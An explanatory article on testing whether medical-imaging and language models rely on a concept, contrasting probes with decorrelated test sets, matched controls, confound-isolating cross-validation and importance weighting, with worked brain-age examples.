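# Testing whether a model relies on a concept: decorrelated test sets and matched controls

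## Why a concept can be readable inside a model without being used

Auditing a model for reliance on a concept means finding out whether its predictions depend on a property a person can name, such as a patient's sex, the position of the scanner table, or a ruler lying next to a mole. The question comes up often in medical imaging, where such properties are correlated with the diagnosis in the training data and a network can learn to detect the property instead of the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. If the rulers in a set of training photographs lie mostly beside melanomas, a network that detects rulers will classify many melanomas correctly without using the appearance of the skin.

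In *ICON decomposition*, a preprint on auditing medical-imaging models, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a person's age from an MRI scan of the brain. They trained it on 10,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network is the *model*, and age is its *target*, the outcome it learns to predict. The 16,661 participants they did not use for training form the *hold-out pool*, from which they drew their test sets. On one test set of 5,000 people, the model missed the true age by 2.89 years on average.

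UK Biobank also records each participant's sex, employment status, blood pressure, position in the scanner and much else. Each of these is a *concept*, a human-understandable property of a case, recorded as a variable. Many of them vary with age. *Correlation* measures how closely two variables are linearly related, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In this pool, the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.4 between age and systolic blood pressure and about 0.3 between age and sex. These are *natural correlations*, the ones present in the pool as UK Biobank collected it. They matter because researchers hope that the gap between a person's predicted and actual age will reveal diseases that speed up the ageing of the brain, and if the prediction depends on income or scanner settings, the gap will too.

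So does the model use sex? That can mean at least three things:

- The prediction changes when the concept changes in the input. Alter a scan so that it shows a brain of the other sex, leave everything else alone, and the predicted age moves.
- Predictions vary with the concept among cases with the same target. Among people who are all 60, the model gives men a higher age on average than women.
- The model's accuracy depends on the correlation between concept and target. Suppose the men in the pool are older than the women. The model can then lower its error by adding a little to the age of anyone with a male-looking brain, and it loses that advantage among people whose sex and age are unrelated.

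A model *relies* on a concept if its predictions depend on the concept or on input features that carry it. This reliance is *proxy use* when it improves accuracy because the concept correlates with the target. Researchers can test for proxy use with a *decorrelated set*, which they resample from the pool until the concept and target no longer correlate. This does not directly test what happens when the concept changes in the input, or whether predictions vary with the concept at a given age.

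A score can vary with a property even when its accuracy doesn't depend on how that property correlates with the target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), a study of scores that researchers extract from language models, gives an example that applies to any kind of score. Let T be 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, let N be some other property coded as 1 or 0, and let the score be T + 0.5N. Flipping N changes the score by 0.5, and the score still varies with N among sick patients alone. But sick patients score 1 or 1.5 and healthy patients score 0 or 0.5, so every sick patient ranks above every healthy one, and accuracy measured by ranking is perfect however N and T correlate.

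A model's predictions can also vary with a concept among examples that share the same target value, even if changing the concept would not change the predictions. Suppose a brain-age model relies on sex, and sex correlates with income. Its predictions for 60-year-olds will then vary with income, but giving one of them a pay rise would not change the prediction, because it would not alter the scan.

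### What a probe measures

The most common way to look for a concept inside a model is to fit a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression, to the model's internal activity. To test for sex, for example, a researcher runs held-out scans through the network, records the activity of one layer, fits a regression that predicts sex from that activity, and scores it on scans not used in the fit. If the regression beats chance, sex is *decodable* from the layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses sex.

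A probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use because the probe and the model apply different weights to the same layer. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the layer's activity. The model computes a predicted age from h with one set of weights. The probe predicts sex from h with another set, which the researcher fits afterwards without reference to the weights that produce the age. Suppose the layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, that vary independently and by equal amounts, and the predicted age depends only on their sum, h₁ + h₂. If the difference h₁ − h₂ encodes sex, a probe recovers it perfectly. But the difference is uncorrelated with the sum across cases, and it can change by any amount without changing the sum or, therefore, the predicted age.

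In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) argue that a network can encode race without using it to detect disease. An earlier study had frozen networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and fitted a new final layer that successfully predicted the patient's racial identity. The study concluded that such networks were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues responded with a toy problem in which the same features can be used to classify either colour or shape, depending on how they are weighted. Shape can be decoded perfectly from the colour classifier's features but has no effect on its answers, so even a perfect probe score doesn't show that a network uses a concept. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity.

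*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to a family of readouts, and a linear probe can miss a concept that a nonlinear one would find. A failed probe is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the concept.

Correlations in the data can make a concept readable from a model's final output even if the model doesn't use it. Probing the output does get rid of the spare weights, since the predicted age is a single number and there is nothing left to reweight. But if the model's errors are unrelated to sex, the correlation between predicted age and sex equals the correlation between predicted age and age multiplied by the correlation between age and sex. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, predicted age correlates with sex at 0.27, even though the model doesn't use sex. Improving the model makes this worse, because a more accurate prediction of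 age also correlates more strongly with everything that correlates with age. When Rane and colleagues probed the output of their brain-age model, employment status scored 0.360 and sex 0.108, on a scale where 0 is chance. These were the two highest scores after age itself. Any number that tracks age will predict retirement, because retired people are older than employed people.

The same team isolated this effect in a skin cancer audit. They removed all 795 pictures with a visible microscope lens from ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, and trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on most of the remainder. This clean model never saw a lens in training, unlike other models that the team deliberately trained to rely on it. They then created nine audit sets from the test data by inserting a synthetic lens into 10% of the melanoma images, then 20%, and so on up to 90%.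 Across these sets, the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94.

Although the model stayed the same, the probe's score for the lens in the last two layers rose with the correlation. It reached 12% of the total over nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes, where an even split would give each about 5.6%. The raw scores showed the same problem. ICON, the team's own method, divides the variation in a layer jointly among all the concepts and the target, and it gave the lens less than 1% in every audit. The mechanism is probably the same as in the brain scans. The last layers of a working classifier separate melanoma from the rest, so once most melanoma images contain a lens, evidence of melanoma predicts the lens.

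Rane and colleagues assumed that the clean model did not rely on the lens, but they did not test this. The omission matters because an unfamiliar object can still shift a network's output. However, the audit data can explain why the score kept rising, and such a shift cannot, because the network and the inserted artifact were the same in all nine audits.

A probe therefore cannot show whether a model uses a concept in any of the three senses. It does not compare a scan with an altered copy, so it cannot show what changing the concept would do. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states this as a proposition and supports it with a construction in which a readout recovers a concept, but the classifier's output depends only on a different variable that interventions on the concept do not change. A probe also pools people of all ages, which mixes variation among people of the same age, such as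 60-year-olds, with variation due to age. The probe's score does not include the model's error in predicting age, so it cannot show how accurate the model would remain if sex and age were uncorrelated.

### What language researchers learned about probes

A probe can find a concept in a network even when that concept could not help with the network's training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help the network judge them. They then probed for tense on separate sentences where it varied. For one typical network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for chance.

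Much of that came from the word embeddings, the ready-made numerical word representations that the networks started from. With random starting values the two scores fell to about 63% and 64%, which is still above chance and still nearly equal. In an artificial task with strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues scattered an irrelevant letter at random over half the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks apparently keep a good deal of information that they have no use for, and larger internal representations kept more of it. (As with the clean skin-cancer model, the design guarantees that the property was useless in training. It does not check whether the finished network's answers would shift with tense.)

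Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a different concern, that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only get right by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe was almost as accurate on the real labels but much less able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels its selectivity. They also found that a linear probe reached 96.3% on a network whose context-processing layers were untrained. Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the information is present in the model's activity, not whether the model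 uses it.

Some later work kept refining the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be described given the model's activity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that did well on random labels (74.48%), even though the paper's other experiments had marked it as the most selective. The paper questioned whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution. Despite this criticism, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks, in a stricter form.

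Klein showed that a probe can itself depend on the wrong attribute. Klein trained probes to separate surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using data in which occupation and gender were strongly correlated. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, changing only the person's gender shifted the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the distance between surgeon and nurse. Training on decorrelated data mostly removed the systematic shift.

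The other approach was to intervene on the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction in a model's activity that carries a property, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed. According to the literature review by Rane and colleagues, the predictions often stayed the same. Recent papers use separate terms for information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes three findings: a probe works on ordinary inputs, the same probe still works on deliberately altered inputs, and editing the activity changes what the robot does. It treats only the third as evidence that the model uses the signal.

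### Why ordinary test error does not settle it

Measuring a model's error on unseen cases, the obvious alternative to probing its internals, usually does not reveal whether it relies on a shortcut. The unseen cases typically come from splitting one data set at random, which leaves the same correlations in the test set as in the training set, as Glocker and colleagues point out for chest X-rays. A shortcut that reduced error in training therefore reduces it in the test too.

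Suppose a test set has 100 melanomas, 90 of them photographed with a ruler, and 100 harmless moles, 10 of them with a ruler. One classifier uses the lesion and is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a ruler. Another uses only the ruler and is also right 90% of the time. A larger test set with the same proportions would not distinguish them. If half the pictures in each class had rulers instead, the first classifier would still be right 90% of the time, but the second would drop to 50%, which is chance.

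Ordinary test error also doesn't settle whether a model uses a concept in the other senses of "use". The score T + 0.5N ranks every patient correctly, so its test result is perfect, even though the score changes whenever N changes.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, ran a version of the ruler experiment in which networks had to report which 3D shapes were present in generated pictures. In one training set, the torus and the icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together or not at all, so the networks could use either shape to report both. On test pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated, the networks recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%, because they had learned one shape and used it to report both. With the full training data, this failure appeared only once the correlation in training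 reached about 0.9; with less data, it appeared at lower correlations. A moderate correlation in the training set is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a proxy, and Heidemann and colleagues could tell where the failure began only by testing on data without the correlation.

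## Building the decorrelated set and its matched control

Heidemann and colleagues generated their own pictures, so they could make as many as they liked with a torus and no icosphere. Researchers who audit a medical model have only the patients in their pool. To build a decorrelated set, they leave the scans unaltered and take a larger share of the patients with rare combinations of traits, such as young people with high blood pressure, and a smaller share of those with common ones.

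The literature often calls a decorrelated set an out-of-distribution (OOD) set. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) uses the term for any test data in which the task's real features and the spurious ones depend on each other differently than in training. Its experiments vary the strength of the spurious correlation in the training data and measure accuracy on a test set that has none. Every case in a decorrelated set comes from the same pool as the ordinary test cases, and only the proportions differ. The set therefore contains no new kinds of input, such as scans from a new hospital, though the name may suggest them.

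### A worked example with four groups

Suppose the concept is high blood pressure and the pool has 1,000 people, half younger and half older. High blood pressure is present in 100 of the 500 younger people and 400 of the 500 older people. Blood pressure and age agree for 800 people (older with high pressure, or younger without it) and disagree for the other 200. Because both variables split the pool in half, their correlation equals the share of people for whom they agree minus the share for whom they disagree, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

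From this pool a researcher can draw two sets of 280 people with nobody in both:

| Group | Pool | Decorrelated set | Matched control set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger, normal pressure | 400 | 70 | 112 |
| Younger, high pressure | 100 | 70 | 28 |
| Older, normal pressure | 100 | 70 | 28 |
| Older, high pressure | 400 | 70 | 112 |
| Correlation of concept and age | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Both sets contain 140 younger and 140 older people. In the decorrelated set, half of each age group has high blood pressure, so a person's blood pressure gives no information about their age group. The control set keeps the pool's four-to-one split by blood pressure within each age group.

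Suppose a brain-age model uses signs of high blood pressure as evidence of age. Its average error is 2.5 years where blood pressure and age agree, and 3.5 years where they disagree. They agree in half of the decorrelated set, so the model's error there is (2.5 + 3.5) / 2 = 3.0 years. They agree in 80% of the control set, so its error there is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.7 years. The error gap is 0.3 years. A model with an average error of 2.7 years in all four groups would have the same error on the control set but a gap of zero.

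The two small groups have only 100 people each, which limits the size of the sets. A decorrelated set of n people needs n/4 from each small group, and the control needs another n/10 from each. The total, 0.35n, cannot exceed 100, so n can be at most 285. The largest size that gives whole numbers in every cell is 280. Without a control, the decorrelated set could have had 400 people.

An easy mistake is to draw the decorrelated set first and then pick the control at random from the people who are left. Taking 70 people from each group for the decorrelated set leaves counts of 330, 30, 30 and 330, which give a correlation of 0.83 between blood pressure and age. The control would then contain too few cases where the two disagree. Its error would be about 2.58 years, and the gap would grow from 0.3 to 0.42 without any change in the model. The researcher can avoid this by setting the control's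 cell counts in advance or by drawing the control first. The problem is smaller when the sets are small compared with the pool.

### Why the decorrelated set needs a control

An error of 3.0 years on a decorrelated set means little without a baseline. The model's ordinary test error may be a misleading baseline because resampling can change more than the correlation.

Age is the main worry, because a brain-age model's errors can depend on age itself. Suppose a model doesn't use blood pressure at all, and its predictions are off by 2 years for people in their fifties and by 4 years for everyone else. Its average error would be 2.8 years on a test set with 60% of its people in their fifties, and 3.2 years on a set with 40%. If balancing blood pressure lowered the share of people in their fifties from 60% to 40%, the error would rise by 0.4 years, and a researcher without a control could mistake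 the increase for proxy use.

Balancing can easily give the decorrelated set a different age distribution from the control. Each age group can contribute only as many people as its scarcest category allows, so a set with as many balanced cases as possible over-represents the ages where both categories are common. Giving both sets the same age distribution removes this difference.

Who is in the pool can also affect the error. Rane and colleagues trained only on people with no earlier neurological or psychiatric diagnosis but kept people with such diagnoses in the hold-out pool. If the model does worse on these people, the error will be higher on any set drawn from the pool, including the control.

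Missing records can also make the control differ from the decorrelated set. A person can enter a set balanced on household income only if UK Biobank has their income. The team's annotated data includes an income for 17,396 of 17,713 people, but a happiness rating for only 13,208. People who skip a question may differ from those who answer it, so it is safer to draw the control only from people with a recorded value.

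A separate control has one advantage over the reference test set of 5,000 people: it goes through the same sampling steps as the decorrelated set. If the control's error differs from the reference error by more than chance would explain, something in the sampling other than the decorrelation has made the cases easier or harder. The reference set could almost serve as the control, since it has the right ages and the natural correlation. With 280 people in the decorrelated set, using the reference set instead of a control of 280 would also cut the chance variation in the gap by about a quarter, but it would not provide this check on the sampling.

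### The full procedure

Rane and colleagues built their version of the test to settle a disagreement between two methods of interpreting the brain-age model. Their own method, ICON, attributed almost all of the model's output that it could explain to age, while linear probes gave high scores to many other concepts. In an August 2026 abstract, they cite the out-of-distribution tests and a retraining experiment as validation of ICON's explanations.

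The team took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age. Two appeared on both lists, which left eight:

- sex
- household income
- employment status
- systolic blood pressure
- how often the person drinks alcohol
- reaction time in a game of Snap
- the position of the scanner table
- the date of the scan

Each concept needs its own pair of sets. The procedure for one concept goes as follows.

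1. Start from the hold-out pool of 16,661 participants.
2. Divide age into 2-year bins. Look up the share of the reference test set of 5,000 people that falls into each bin, and give both new sets the same shares. If 8% of the reference set is aged 50 or 51, a set of 500 needs 40 people of that age.
3. Divide the concept into groups. A categorical concept such as sex already has them. For a continuous concept such as blood pressure, use quantile bins, which split the people into equally large groups from lowest to highest. Compute the cut points once for all ages together.
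4. Fill the decorrelated set. Within each age bin, take equal numbers from every group of the concept. The 40 people aged 50 or 51 become 20 men and 20 women.
5. Fill the control set with different people. Use the same number from each age bin, but leave the concept at its natural mix. The 40 people aged 50 or 51 might be 17 men and 23 women.
6. Check both sets against the acceptance thresholds. If no pair of sets meets them, declare the test infeasible for this concept.
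7. Run the model on both sets and subtract the control error from the decorrelated error.

The team trained the network five times, each time on a different four-fifths of the training participants, which gave five gaps per concept. They matched the sets for all concepts and all five networks to the same reference set, so the gaps for sex and blood pressure, for example, refer to people of the same ages.

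The quantile bins in step 3 need to be global, with the same blood pressure cut points at every age. If a researcher instead computed fifths separately within each age bin, each bin would already contain equal numbers from each of its own fifths, and balancing them would change nothing. The "top fifth" would mean a higher pressure at 68 than at 42, so blood pressure would be just as correlated with age as before. With global cut points, the researcher has to search for 42-year-olds whose pressure is high enough for the top group.

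### Why equal shares remove the correlation

Let B be a person's age bin and C their concept group, and let there be K groups. Step 4 makes the share of each group the same in every age bin:

P(C = k | B = b) = 1/K for every k and b.

Averaging over the age bins gives P(C = k) = 1/K for the set as a whole. The share of people who are in age bin b and also in group k is therefore

P(B = b, C = k) = P(B = b) × 1/K = P(B = b) × P(C = k),

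which is the definition of independence. Zero correlation follows from it, but independence is the stronger property. A concept that is common among the youngest and oldest people and rare in between can have a correlation of zero with age and still carry information about it. Equal shares remove that kind of relationship too.

The proof only requires each category's share to be constant across bins, so the shares don't have to be equal. Gender would be just as independent of age in a set with 30% men in every age bin. Equal shares are the simplest choice, although they change how common each category is.

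The result is exact for the bins, but the model predicts age in years, so a little correlation can remain inside a bin. Among people aged 50 or 51, for example, the men may still be slightly older. For sex, this hardly matters with two-year bins. Ages spread evenly over two years have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.58 years, compared with 7.5 years in the reference set. If sex and age have a correlation of 0.3 and the trend is steady, the part that remains within bins is roughly 0.3 × (0.58 / 7.5)², or 0.002. With 10-year bins, it is about 0.04.

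Continuous concepts have a second source of leftover correlation, because people in the same quantile bin can have quite different values. Systolic blood pressure in the team's data ranged from 81 to 252, with a mean of about 140, so the top bin might contain a 45-year-old at 160 and a 68-year-old at 200. Even if every age bin contributes the same number of people to the top bin, the older people may still have higher pressures. More quantile bins would reduce this correlation, but they would also divide each age bin into more cells, and each cell needs enough people.

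### The acceptance thresholds

Rane and colleagues accepted a pair of sets only if it met four limits.

The correlation between concept and age in the decorrelated set had to stay below 0.03. This limit catches the leftovers just described and any cell with too few examples. If some correlation remains, a model that uses the concept still benefits from doing so, and the gap comes out too small. The limit is strict for a small set. In a random sample of 200 people, two unrelated variables typically correlate by chance at about 0.07 in either direction, so a researcher who sampled from a balanced population would often exceed the limit. Fixing the count in every cell avoids this problem.

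The mean age had to be within 0.05 years, or about 18 days, of the reference set's. This limit keeps a set from being easier or harder to predict because its people are older or younger overall. Two sets that meet the limit can differ in mean age by at most 0.1 years. Even if the model's average error rose by 0.1 years for each year of age, that difference would shift the gap by only 0.01 years.

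Two sets can have the same mean age even if one is full of people in their fifties and the other has many 40- and 70-year-olds. Requiring the variance to be within 1% of the reference value rules this out. Under that limit, a standard deviation of 7.5 years can change by only about 0.04 years.

Because step 2 fixes the number of people in each age bin, nearly all large sets should pass both age limits. A small set can fail even when its bins are filled correctly, because ages still vary by chance within each 2-year bin. In a set of 200, this variation would typically move the mean by about 0.04 years and the variance by about 1%. If a set fails, the researcher would have to draw again.

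Finally, each set needed at least 200 people. This protects against gaps caused by a few unusual cases, but the minimum is low. The absolute errors in the reference set have a standard deviation of about 2.2 years, so with 200 people in each set, chance alone would typically move the gap by 0.22 years. That is almost as large as the gap in the four-group example.

None of the limits applies to the correlation in the control set. As the four-group example showed, the control inflates the gap if its correlation is too strong and shrinks the gap if it is too weak. Rane and colleagues plot the correlations for both sets, so readers can check that the control kept its natural correlation. The paper could easily have also set an explicit limit on how far the control's correlation could differ from the natural value.

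### Why employment status and scan date failed

Six of the eight concepts produced an acceptable pair of sets. Employment status and acquisition date (the date of the scan) did not, because they were too closely tied to age.

Employment status can be hard to balance across age groups. In the team's annotated data, 72% of people were employed, 22% were retired and 6% were unemployed. Participants were aged 40 to 70. A decorrelated set needs equal numbers of employed, retired and unemployed people in every age bin, including the youngest, but very few people have retired by 41. If the pool contains no retired people in the youngest bin, that bin can't be balanced.

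Without the bin for ages 40 and 41, the set's age distribution would no longer match the reference set's. Filling the bin with employed people would keep the ages matched but bring back the correlation. The researcher could limit the test to people between 55 and 65, among whom both work and retirement are common, but the result would cover a narrower group and the set would fail the variance limit.

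A nearly empty cell can cause this too. Suppose an age bin holds 3% of the reference set, and the pool has m retired people in that bin. A decorrelated set of n people needs 0.03n people from the bin, a third of them retired, so n can be at most 100m. If m is 2, the set can have at most 200 people, which just meets the minimum. If m is 1, the limit is 100 and the test fails, even if the pool has thousands of people in every other cell.

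The overall correlation between a concept and age is an imperfect guide to whether the test will work, because the test needs people in every combination of age bin and concept group. A moderate correlation spread evenly over all ages leaves some people in each combination, but a concept with the same correlation fails if one of its categories is missing at one end of the age range. A researcher can check for this before running the model by counting the people in each combination.

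The scan date probably failed for the same reason. The scans took place between 2014 and 2019, and date is a continuous variable, so the procedure needs equal numbers from each period in every age bin. If the clinics scanned few of the youngest or oldest participants in one of those periods, the corresponding cells are almost empty.

A larger pool can fill a cell that has too few examples, but it helps little when the combination barely exists. An earlier version of the preprint used a hold-out pool of 11,354 people. The current pool is almost 50% larger, and the same two concepts still fail.

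These were also the two concepts that most needed testing. Employment status had the highest probe score after age, and scan date had the highest ICON score. For employment status this is hardly a coincidence, since a strong correlation with age both raises the probe score and empties the cells. The resampling test is therefore most likely to be unavailable for the concepts that track age most closely, which would also be the most useful proxies for a model to learn. For employment status and scan date, Rane and colleagues had to rely on a conditional independence test alone.

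## Other ways to remove the correlation, and what they cost in data

Rane and colleagues had to cut continuous concepts such as blood pressure into groups to balance them, and the test failed whenever a combination of group and age had almost no cases. Other researchers do without the groups, keep more of the cases, or vary the correlation instead of removing it. None of these methods can supply a combination that is missing from the pool. They use up different amounts of data, and some test something slightly different.

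### Removing cases until the dependence is gone

Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, wanted to know whether brain scans predict a trait such as age or merely pick up something that goes with it, such as head motion. Neuroimaging papers usually call such a concept a *confound*. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher splits the data at random into a training part and a test part, trains a model, tests it, and repeats this with new splits. In *confound-isolating cross-validation*, the researcher chooses the test part so that it is also a decorrelated set. With y for the target and c for the concept, the steps are:

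1. Start with every case in the test set.
2. Estimate how common each value of y is, each value of c, and each combination of the two. Chyzhyk and colleagues use kernel density estimates, which place a small bell curve on every case and add the curves up. This gives smooth estimates of p(y), p(c) and p(y, c) without any bins.
3. For each case, compute the ratio p(y, c) / [p(y) p(c)]. It is above 1 for combinations that are more common than they would be if y and c were independent, and below 1 for rarer ones.
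4. Draw four cases at random, with probabilities proportional to this ratio, and remove them from the test set.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining cases. Stop when one fifth of the original cases are left, and train the model on all the others.

In the four-group example, the ratio is 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6 for people whose blood pressure and age agree, and 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4 for the rest. Each person in the common groups is therefore four times as likely to go, and because there are also four times as many of them, they make up about 94% of the first removals. As the correlation falls, both ratios approach 1 and the removals become purely random. (Removing four cases at a time is a compromise: it is faster than removing one, and still gradual enough for the sample sizes in the study.)

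Chyzhyk and colleagues illustrate the method with 608 people aged 18 to 88 from CamCan, a Cambridge study of ageing. The target is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the concept is age. Removing half the people weakened the correlation between the two from −0.67 to −0.17. For the final test set, the paper gives a correlation of −0.07 in the text and −0.007 in a figure caption. The caption also gives a P value of 0.02, which fits neither, because among about 120 people even a correlation of 0.07 would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. Both values are close to zero, but only −0.007 is within the limit of 0.03 that Rane and colleagues set.

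A strong correlation also makes the test sets overlap more. Older people with high scores are rare, so the procedure tends to keep the same ones every time. Two random test sets that each hold a fifth of the data share 20% of their cases on average. Chyzhyk and colleagues measured 27% when they predicted age in UK Biobank, 30% for age in CamCan, and 36% for fluid intelligence. In the last case, about 44 of some 120 people appear in both sets, compared with 24 expected by chance. With an even stronger correlation, every run could select the same people, and ten rounds of cross-validation would then provide little more information than one.

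The training data change too. Suppose the test set takes 50 people from each of the four groups in the earlier example. Among the 800 people left for training, the correlation between blood pressure and age rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A model trained on them is more likely to use blood pressure than one trained on the full pool, so the test may overstate how much the final model relies on it.

### What the method found

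The study's brain models were regressions on functional connectivity, a measure of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. For a comparison without images, Chyzhyk and colleagues also predicted the income of 8,556 UK Biobank participants from social, demographic and mental health data, with educational qualifications as the concept. The table gives the average errors, with chance-level errors in brackets, which the researchers obtained by shuffling the target values.

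| Target | Concept | Error on ordinary test sets | Error on decorrelated sets | P value on decorrelated sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age, CamCan | Head motion | 6.17 (16.00) | 6.49 (15.21) | below 0.001 |
| Age, UK Biobank | Head motion | 4.82 (6.95) | 5.08 (7.26) | below 0.001 |
| Fluid intelligence, CamCan | Age | 4.10 (6.05) | 4.31 (4.60) | 0.06 |
| Income, UK Biobank | Qualifications | 0.79 (0.93) | 0.85 (0.94) | above 0.99 |

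Both age models remained far better than chance, so they must use more than head motion.

For fluid intelligence, the error rose by only 0.21 points, but the chance error fell from 6.05 to 4.60, so the model's advantage over chance shrank from 1.95 points to 0.29. The chance error probably fell because the procedure first removes the very young and very old, who account for most of the extreme scores. The remaining test set has a narrow range of scores, so even a bad guess is not far off. The method does not hold the distribution of the target fixed and has no matched control to reveal the change, so Chyzhyk and colleagues compare each error with its own chance level rather than with the ordinary error.

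They conclude that age accounts for all of the model's success at predicting fluid intelligence. A P value of 0.06 is weak support for such a strong claim, because the error was still a little below chance and each test set had only about 120 people.

The income result is weaker still. The error on the decorrelated sets was again below chance on average, but its standard deviation across test sets was 0.130, compared with 0.014 on ordinary ones. The high P value may reflect this noise as much as any reliance on qualifications. Chyzhyk and colleagues think qualifications and the other variables probably both contribute.

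A more traditional remedy is to estimate the part of each input that the concept can predict and subtract it before training. For predicting age in UK Biobank, this gave an error of 8.23 years, worse than the chance level of 7.12. Head motion and brain ageing share some signal, so subtracting what head motion predicts also removes some of the information about age. Using decorrelated sets left the scans unchanged, and the model could still predict age.

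### Weighting the cases instead of discarding them

A researcher can also keep every case and count the rare ones more heavily. Let L(y, c) be the model's average error among cases with target y and concept c. If y and c were independent, the overall error would be the sum of p(y) p(c) L(y, c) over all combinations. In the pool, the combinations occur with frequency p(y, c), so the researcher multiplies each case's error by

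w(y, c) = p(y) p(c) / p(y, c)

and averages over the pool. This is *importance weighting*. The weight is the reciprocal of the ratio that Chyzhyk and colleagues use for removal, so the cases they would be most likely to discard get the smallest weights.

In the four-group example, people whose blood pressure and age agree get a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625, and the others get 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 3.5 = 3.0 years, the same as on the decorrelated set. The unweighted error is 2.7 years, so the gap is again 0.3 years, now computed from all 1,000 people instead of two sets of 280. The weights leave the overall distribution of age unchanged, so the unweighted pool can serve as the control.

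Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, derive these weights under two conditions. People with the same target and concept values must have the same kind of scans in the pool as in the imagined population without the correlation, and every combination of values that occurs in that population must also occur in the pool. Weighting therefore doesn't solve the problem for employment status. Even if the pool has one retired 41-year-old, that person's error has to represent a whole group.

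Rao and colleagues applied the weights to training rather than to test errors, and found no benefit. In their first experiment, they predicted scores on a short dementia test from brain scans. They trained on samples of 100 people in which men had the higher scores, and tested on 200 people in whom sex and score had no significant association. In another experiment, they predicted age, and the concept was the hospital that took the scan. Weighted training gave exactly the same predictions as ordinary training in three of eight samples in the first experiment and six of eight in the second. A likely reason is that a model with 157,026 image features and 100 training cases can fit every case closely whatever its weight. Training on samples without the correlation did help. These results don't count against weighting the errors of a finished model, since those weights only change how the researcher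 averages the errors.

### How much data each method uses up

When a binary concept and a binary target each split the pool in half, the share of data lost depends only on their correlation r. The two common combinations each make up (1 + r)/4 of the pool, and the two rare ones each make up (1 − r)/4.

In a decorrelated set with equal cells, each cell can hold only as many people as the rarest combination contains. The set can therefore include at most 4 × (1 − r)/4 = 1 − r of the pool.

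Weighting keeps everyone, but an average with unequal weights is less precise than a plain average over the same number of cases. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, assuming that errors are equally variable in every cell. It equals (Σw)² / Σw². Here the weights are 1/(1 + r) for the common combinations and 1/(1 − r) for the rare ones. Their average is 1, and the average of their squares is

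(1 + r)/2 × 1/(1 + r)² + (1 − r)/2 × 1/(1 − r)² = 1/(1 − r²).

The effective share of the pool is therefore 1 − r².

| Correlation r | Decorrelated set alone, 1 − r | Decorrelated set if an equally large control must also fit, (1 − r)/(2 − r) | Weighting, 1 − r² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 70% | 41% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 19% |

Weighting always increases the usable data on this measure, by a factor of 1 + r, but never quite doubles it. At a correlation of 0.9, a pool of 1,000 people is equivalent to 190 with weights and 100 without. The separate control reduces the usable data substantially when the correlation is weak and hardly at all when it is strong, because a strongly correlated control needs very few of the rare cases.

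These figures are too optimistic for continuous variables. If age and blood pressure were both normally distributed, the same calculation would give an effective share of √(1 − 4r²) / (1 − r²), which is 88% at a correlation of 0.3, 71% at 0.4 and zero at 0.5. The rarest combinations, such as a very old person with very low blood pressure, have weights with no upper limit, so a handful of them dominate the average. Real ages have a minimum and a maximum, so the share would not be exactly zero. Still, at the correlation of −0.67 between age and fluid intelligence, a weighted test would depend on very few people. Researchers can cap the largest weights, but this brings back part of the correlation.

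### Reversing the correlation or changing it in steps

Some researchers test a model on data where the correlation is reversed rather than removed. In the four-group example, a fully reversed set contains only older people with normal blood pressure and younger people with high blood pressure. The model's error on that set is 3.5 years, 0.8 years above its error at the natural correlation. With the decorrelated set, the gap was only 0.3 years.

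The larger gap is easier to detect, but it reflects the same dependence. Once a model is trained, its average error on such sets is linear in the test correlation s. When each age group and each blood pressure group contains half the people, the two variables agree for a share (1 + s)/2 of the set, so the error is 3.0 − 0.5s. Two test correlations are enough to determine this line, so testing at ten mostly checks the sampling, at least for measures that average over cases.

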